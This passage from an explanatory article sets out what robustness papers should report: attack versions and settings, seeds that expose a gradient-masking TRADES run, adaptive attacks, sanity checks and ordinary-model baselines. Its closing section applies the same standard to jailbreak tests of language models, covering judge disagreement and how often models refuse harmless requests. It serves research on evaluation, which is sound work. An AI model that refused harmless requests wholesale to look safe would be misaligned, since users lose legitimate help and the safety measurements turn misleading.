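The name "AutoAttack" does not fully identify an attack either, so a report should also give the version and settings. One copy of the code, in a project hosted on Hugging Face, has four versions, called standard, plus, rand and custom. It also lets users change the number of APGD steps, and its default ε is 0.3, far above the usual budget for CIFAR-10. These details matter all the more because robustness tests often give different attacks unequal amounts of computation, as Cinà and colleagues complain.

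A report should also link to an unchanged copy of the code used in the experiments. Such a link would have avoided the confusion Carlini had with SABRE's four releases.

### Seeds can reveal a failed run

Repeated runs supply error bars and can also reveal failed training runs. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained TRADES ten times on CIFAR-100, changing only the seed. In seven runs, accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The table compares a normal run with a failed one.

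| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Failed | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The failed network masks its gradients. It scores higher than the normal one on clean images and under PGD-10, so a team that kept its best run by either measure would publish the failed network.

How often this happened depended on settings that many papers leave out. These runs used a TRADES penalty weight of 3 and batches of 256. All ten runs failed with batches of 128, and none failed with batches of 512. Raising the penalty weight to 6, as in the original TRADES experiments, left at most one failure in ten at any batch size. Readers of a paper that gives only "TRADES on CIFAR-100" therefore cannot tell whether to expect this problem, but one extra test with Square Attack would detect it.

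### When to require an adaptive attack

AutoAttack is usually enough for standard networks, but a defence that changes how the network computes its answer needs an adaptive attack, even if no part of it looks suspicious. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks whose gradients are masked even though the added front end is an ordinary, fully differentiable convolutional network. Square Attack could partly expose these networks, but random combinations of several of them came close to the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

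A minimum standard for adaptive attacks is hard to set because their quality depends on the attacker's skill. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) is a good model for what to report. For each of thirteen defences, it describes how the defence worked, why it might still be vulnerable, what was tried first and how the results led to the final attack. An account like this lets readers judge how hard a team tried to break its own defence.

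Sanity checks need much less space. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) fits most of them into one table row. A network trained with TRADES and weight perturbation scored 85.36% on clean images, 83.93% on FGSM examples made on another network and 63.49% on FGSM examples made on the network itself. PGD lowered this to 59.22% with 20 steps, 59.11% with 100 and 59.08% with 500. Accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger and barely changed after 20 PGD steps, as expected if the attack is working.

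Such checks can show that an attack has failed but cannot prove that it has found every harmful change. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) therefore calls earlier numerical indicators of this kind "passive" hints.

### Comparing with an ordinary model

Readers need an ordinary model's clean accuracy to judge how much a defence lowers it. A robust model with 84% clean accuracy has lost 2 percentage points if an ordinary network would have scored 86%, but 12 if it would have scored 96%. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026) measures this change for 186 robust models on RobustBench by subtracting an ordinary model's clean accuracy from each robust model's.

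The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Robust models are on average 7.7 to 29.5 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on each dataset. This comparison is useful to someone who can choose any classifier, but it combines the effect of adversarial training with the effect of using an older or smaller network. To separate the two, Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, or of a similar one if no figure was available for the same architecture.

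| Track | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 41 of 96 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 9 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 10 of 38 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 30 of 30 |

The matched gaps range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate, all of them on the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the approximate matches probably make the gap look too small. Bunzel found no ordinary accuracy for the large WRN-70-16 and used WRN-40-8's 95.34% instead, but even WRN-28-10, which is smaller than WRN-70-16, reaches 96.0%.

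The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 looks too high. The most robust model on that dataset has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. That is WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, apparently used here by mistake. An ordinary WRN-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The same mistake probably affects other models, since the largest gap listed for CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, would require an ordinary accuracy above 88%. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is more reliable, though it comes from ten models.

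Even exactly matched networks come from different teams and were trained with different recipes. About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks also used extra data, which tends to raise clean accuracy and so hides part of the clean accuracy lost to robust training.

These problems strengthen Bunzel's case that every paper should report an ordinary baseline. If each team trained its own network once without attacks, nobody would need approximate matches. The extra run would take only about 9% of the compute of a single adversarial run with ten-step PGD.

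But a recipe that suits adversarial training may not suit ordinary training, so a paper should also quote the best published accuracy for the architecture.

### The same result, reported twice

The next table shows two reports of one invented result on CIFAR-10. The method, M, changes only the loss used in adversarial training.

| Item | Full report | Typical report | What readers cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
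| Threat model | Any wrong label, white-box, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, pixels from 0 to 1 | ε = 8 | Which norm? |
| Preprocessing | Normalisation inside the model, nothing else | Not stated | Did the attack have its full budget? |
| Architecture | ResNet-18 for 32 × 32 images, 11 million parameters | ResNet-18 | Is it the standard version? |
| Data | 49,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 1,000 more held out | CIFAR-10 | Were there generated images? |
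| Recipe | SGD, 110 epochs, batches of 128, weight decay 0.0005, weight averaging; the rest in a settings file | SGD, 110 epochs | Did M and the baseline share a recipe? |
| Tuning | 20 runs per method, scored on held-out images | Not stated | Did anyone tune the baseline? |
| Cost | 2 hours per run on one graphics card, 46 runs | Not stated | Is M slower than PGD-AT? |
| Checkpoint | Best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images; the last one scores 0.4 points lower | Not stated | Did the team choose it on the test set? |
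| Seeds | 3 per method | Not stated | Is this an average or the best run? |
| Test sample | All 10,000 test images | 1,000 test images | Which 1,000? |
| Clean accuracy | M 82.1%, PGD-AT 82.4%, ordinary ResNet-18 94.6% | M 82.3% | How much accuracy did robustness cost? |
| Attack | AutoAttack, standard version, original code at a fixed version | PGD-20 | What step size, loss and code? |
| Robust accuracy | M 51.2% ± 0.2, PGD-AT 50.5% ± 0.2 | M 55.4%, PGD-AT 51.0% from an earlier paper | How much of the gap comes from M? |
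| Adaptive attack | None, because the network is standard and AutoAttack gave no warning | Not stated | Does M need one? |
| Sanity checks | FGSM 60.3%, PGD-20 54.9%, PGD-40 54.8%, Square Attack 57.6%; 0% at ε = 0.5 | None | Did the attack work? |
| Release | Code, settings, six checkpoints and the result for every image | Code on request | Can anyone check the result? |

M leads by 4.4 points in the typical report and by 0.7 in the full one, although neither contains a false number. The typical report gives M's best run on a small sample under a weaker attack, and takes its baseline from an earlier paper that did not use weight averaging. The 0.7-point lead is more than four times its standard error over three seeds, so M is probably a real but small improvement. With per-image results, readers could also run McNemar's test on any pair of the released networks.

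### What small groups can skip

Most of these items take only a few lines to report, and the team already knows its ε, weight decay, checkpoint rule and test images. Storing models is also cheap. Croce and colleagues' original collection of more than 80 models took up 24 GB, on a storage plan that cost $2 a month.

Tuning takes most of the compute, accounting for 40 of the 46 runs in the invented example, or 80 of 92 hours. A group without enough compute for this could train both methods with published default settings and state that it tuned neither. The comparison would be weaker, but readers would know why, and it would still be better than tuning only the new method.

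Repeated runs are practical for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but often not on ImageNet. A sensible compromise is to run three seeds on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, and to avoid claiming small improvements from the single run.

During development, an attack that needs less compute is accurate enough for discarding bad ideas, but the final comparison needs the full AutoAttack. For one of their analyses, Croce and colleagues used targeted APGD with three target classes and 20 steps each, and the results were within 0.5 points of the full evaluation on average. On one graphics card, the full attack took 1.6 hours for a ResNet-18 on RobustBench's ImageNet sample and 6.6 hours for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100.

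A group testing a standard network can also leave out provable bounds, random-noise attacks and examples transferred from other models if the basic sanity checks look normal. A robustness curve needs only a few values of ε on 1,000 images, since it serves here mainly to reveal a broken attack.

Incomplete reporting often leaves other researchers to do the missing work. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-examined published defences and spent five times as long rewriting them as attacking them. They also estimate that only one paper re-evaluates existing defences for every ten that propose new ones, so few errors are likely to be found if researchers must rebuild a result before they can check it.

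A standard form would make the information easier to find. The format described in model-index's *How it works* already has fields for training time, hardware, code and weights, but every field except the model's name is optional. Conferences could require more. Authors might fill in the form without thinking, which the first item of the 2019 checklist warns against, and reviewers would still have to judge whether an adaptive attack reported on the form was any good.

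### Tests of language models

Much of this standard also applies to safety tests of language models, which measure how often a model gives a harmful answer when someone tries to provoke one. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with test samples and preprocessing. Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use as few as 40, often without explaining how they chose them. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The equivalent of preprocessing is the choice of system prompt, numerical precision and chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. In one test of a single model, the measured success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices for such details.

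Attacks on language models are harder to score than attacks on image classifiers, because no answer key shows whether a reply is harmful. Most teams use another language model as a judge. When Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than 5 million replies, the measured success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks. They recommend reporting results from more than one judge and checking about 100 replies by hand. In many tests, the model always picks the most likely next word, while deployed chatbots usually pick with some randomness, so a model can pass the test and still give harmful replies in use. Sampling several replies per prompt is more realistic, but one flagged reply should not be enough to count the attack as a success. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one of 100 harmless replies about 63% of the time, if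 its errors were independent.

How often a model refuses harmless requests is the counterpart of clean accuracy. Without this measure, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. Beyer and colleagues want papers to report it alongside robustness. They acknowledge that larger tests require more resources and that a small test can be enough to detect a large effect. They therefore suggest using a fixed small set for development and the full set for the main claims, similar to using a quick attack while developing an image classifier and AutoAttack for the final result.
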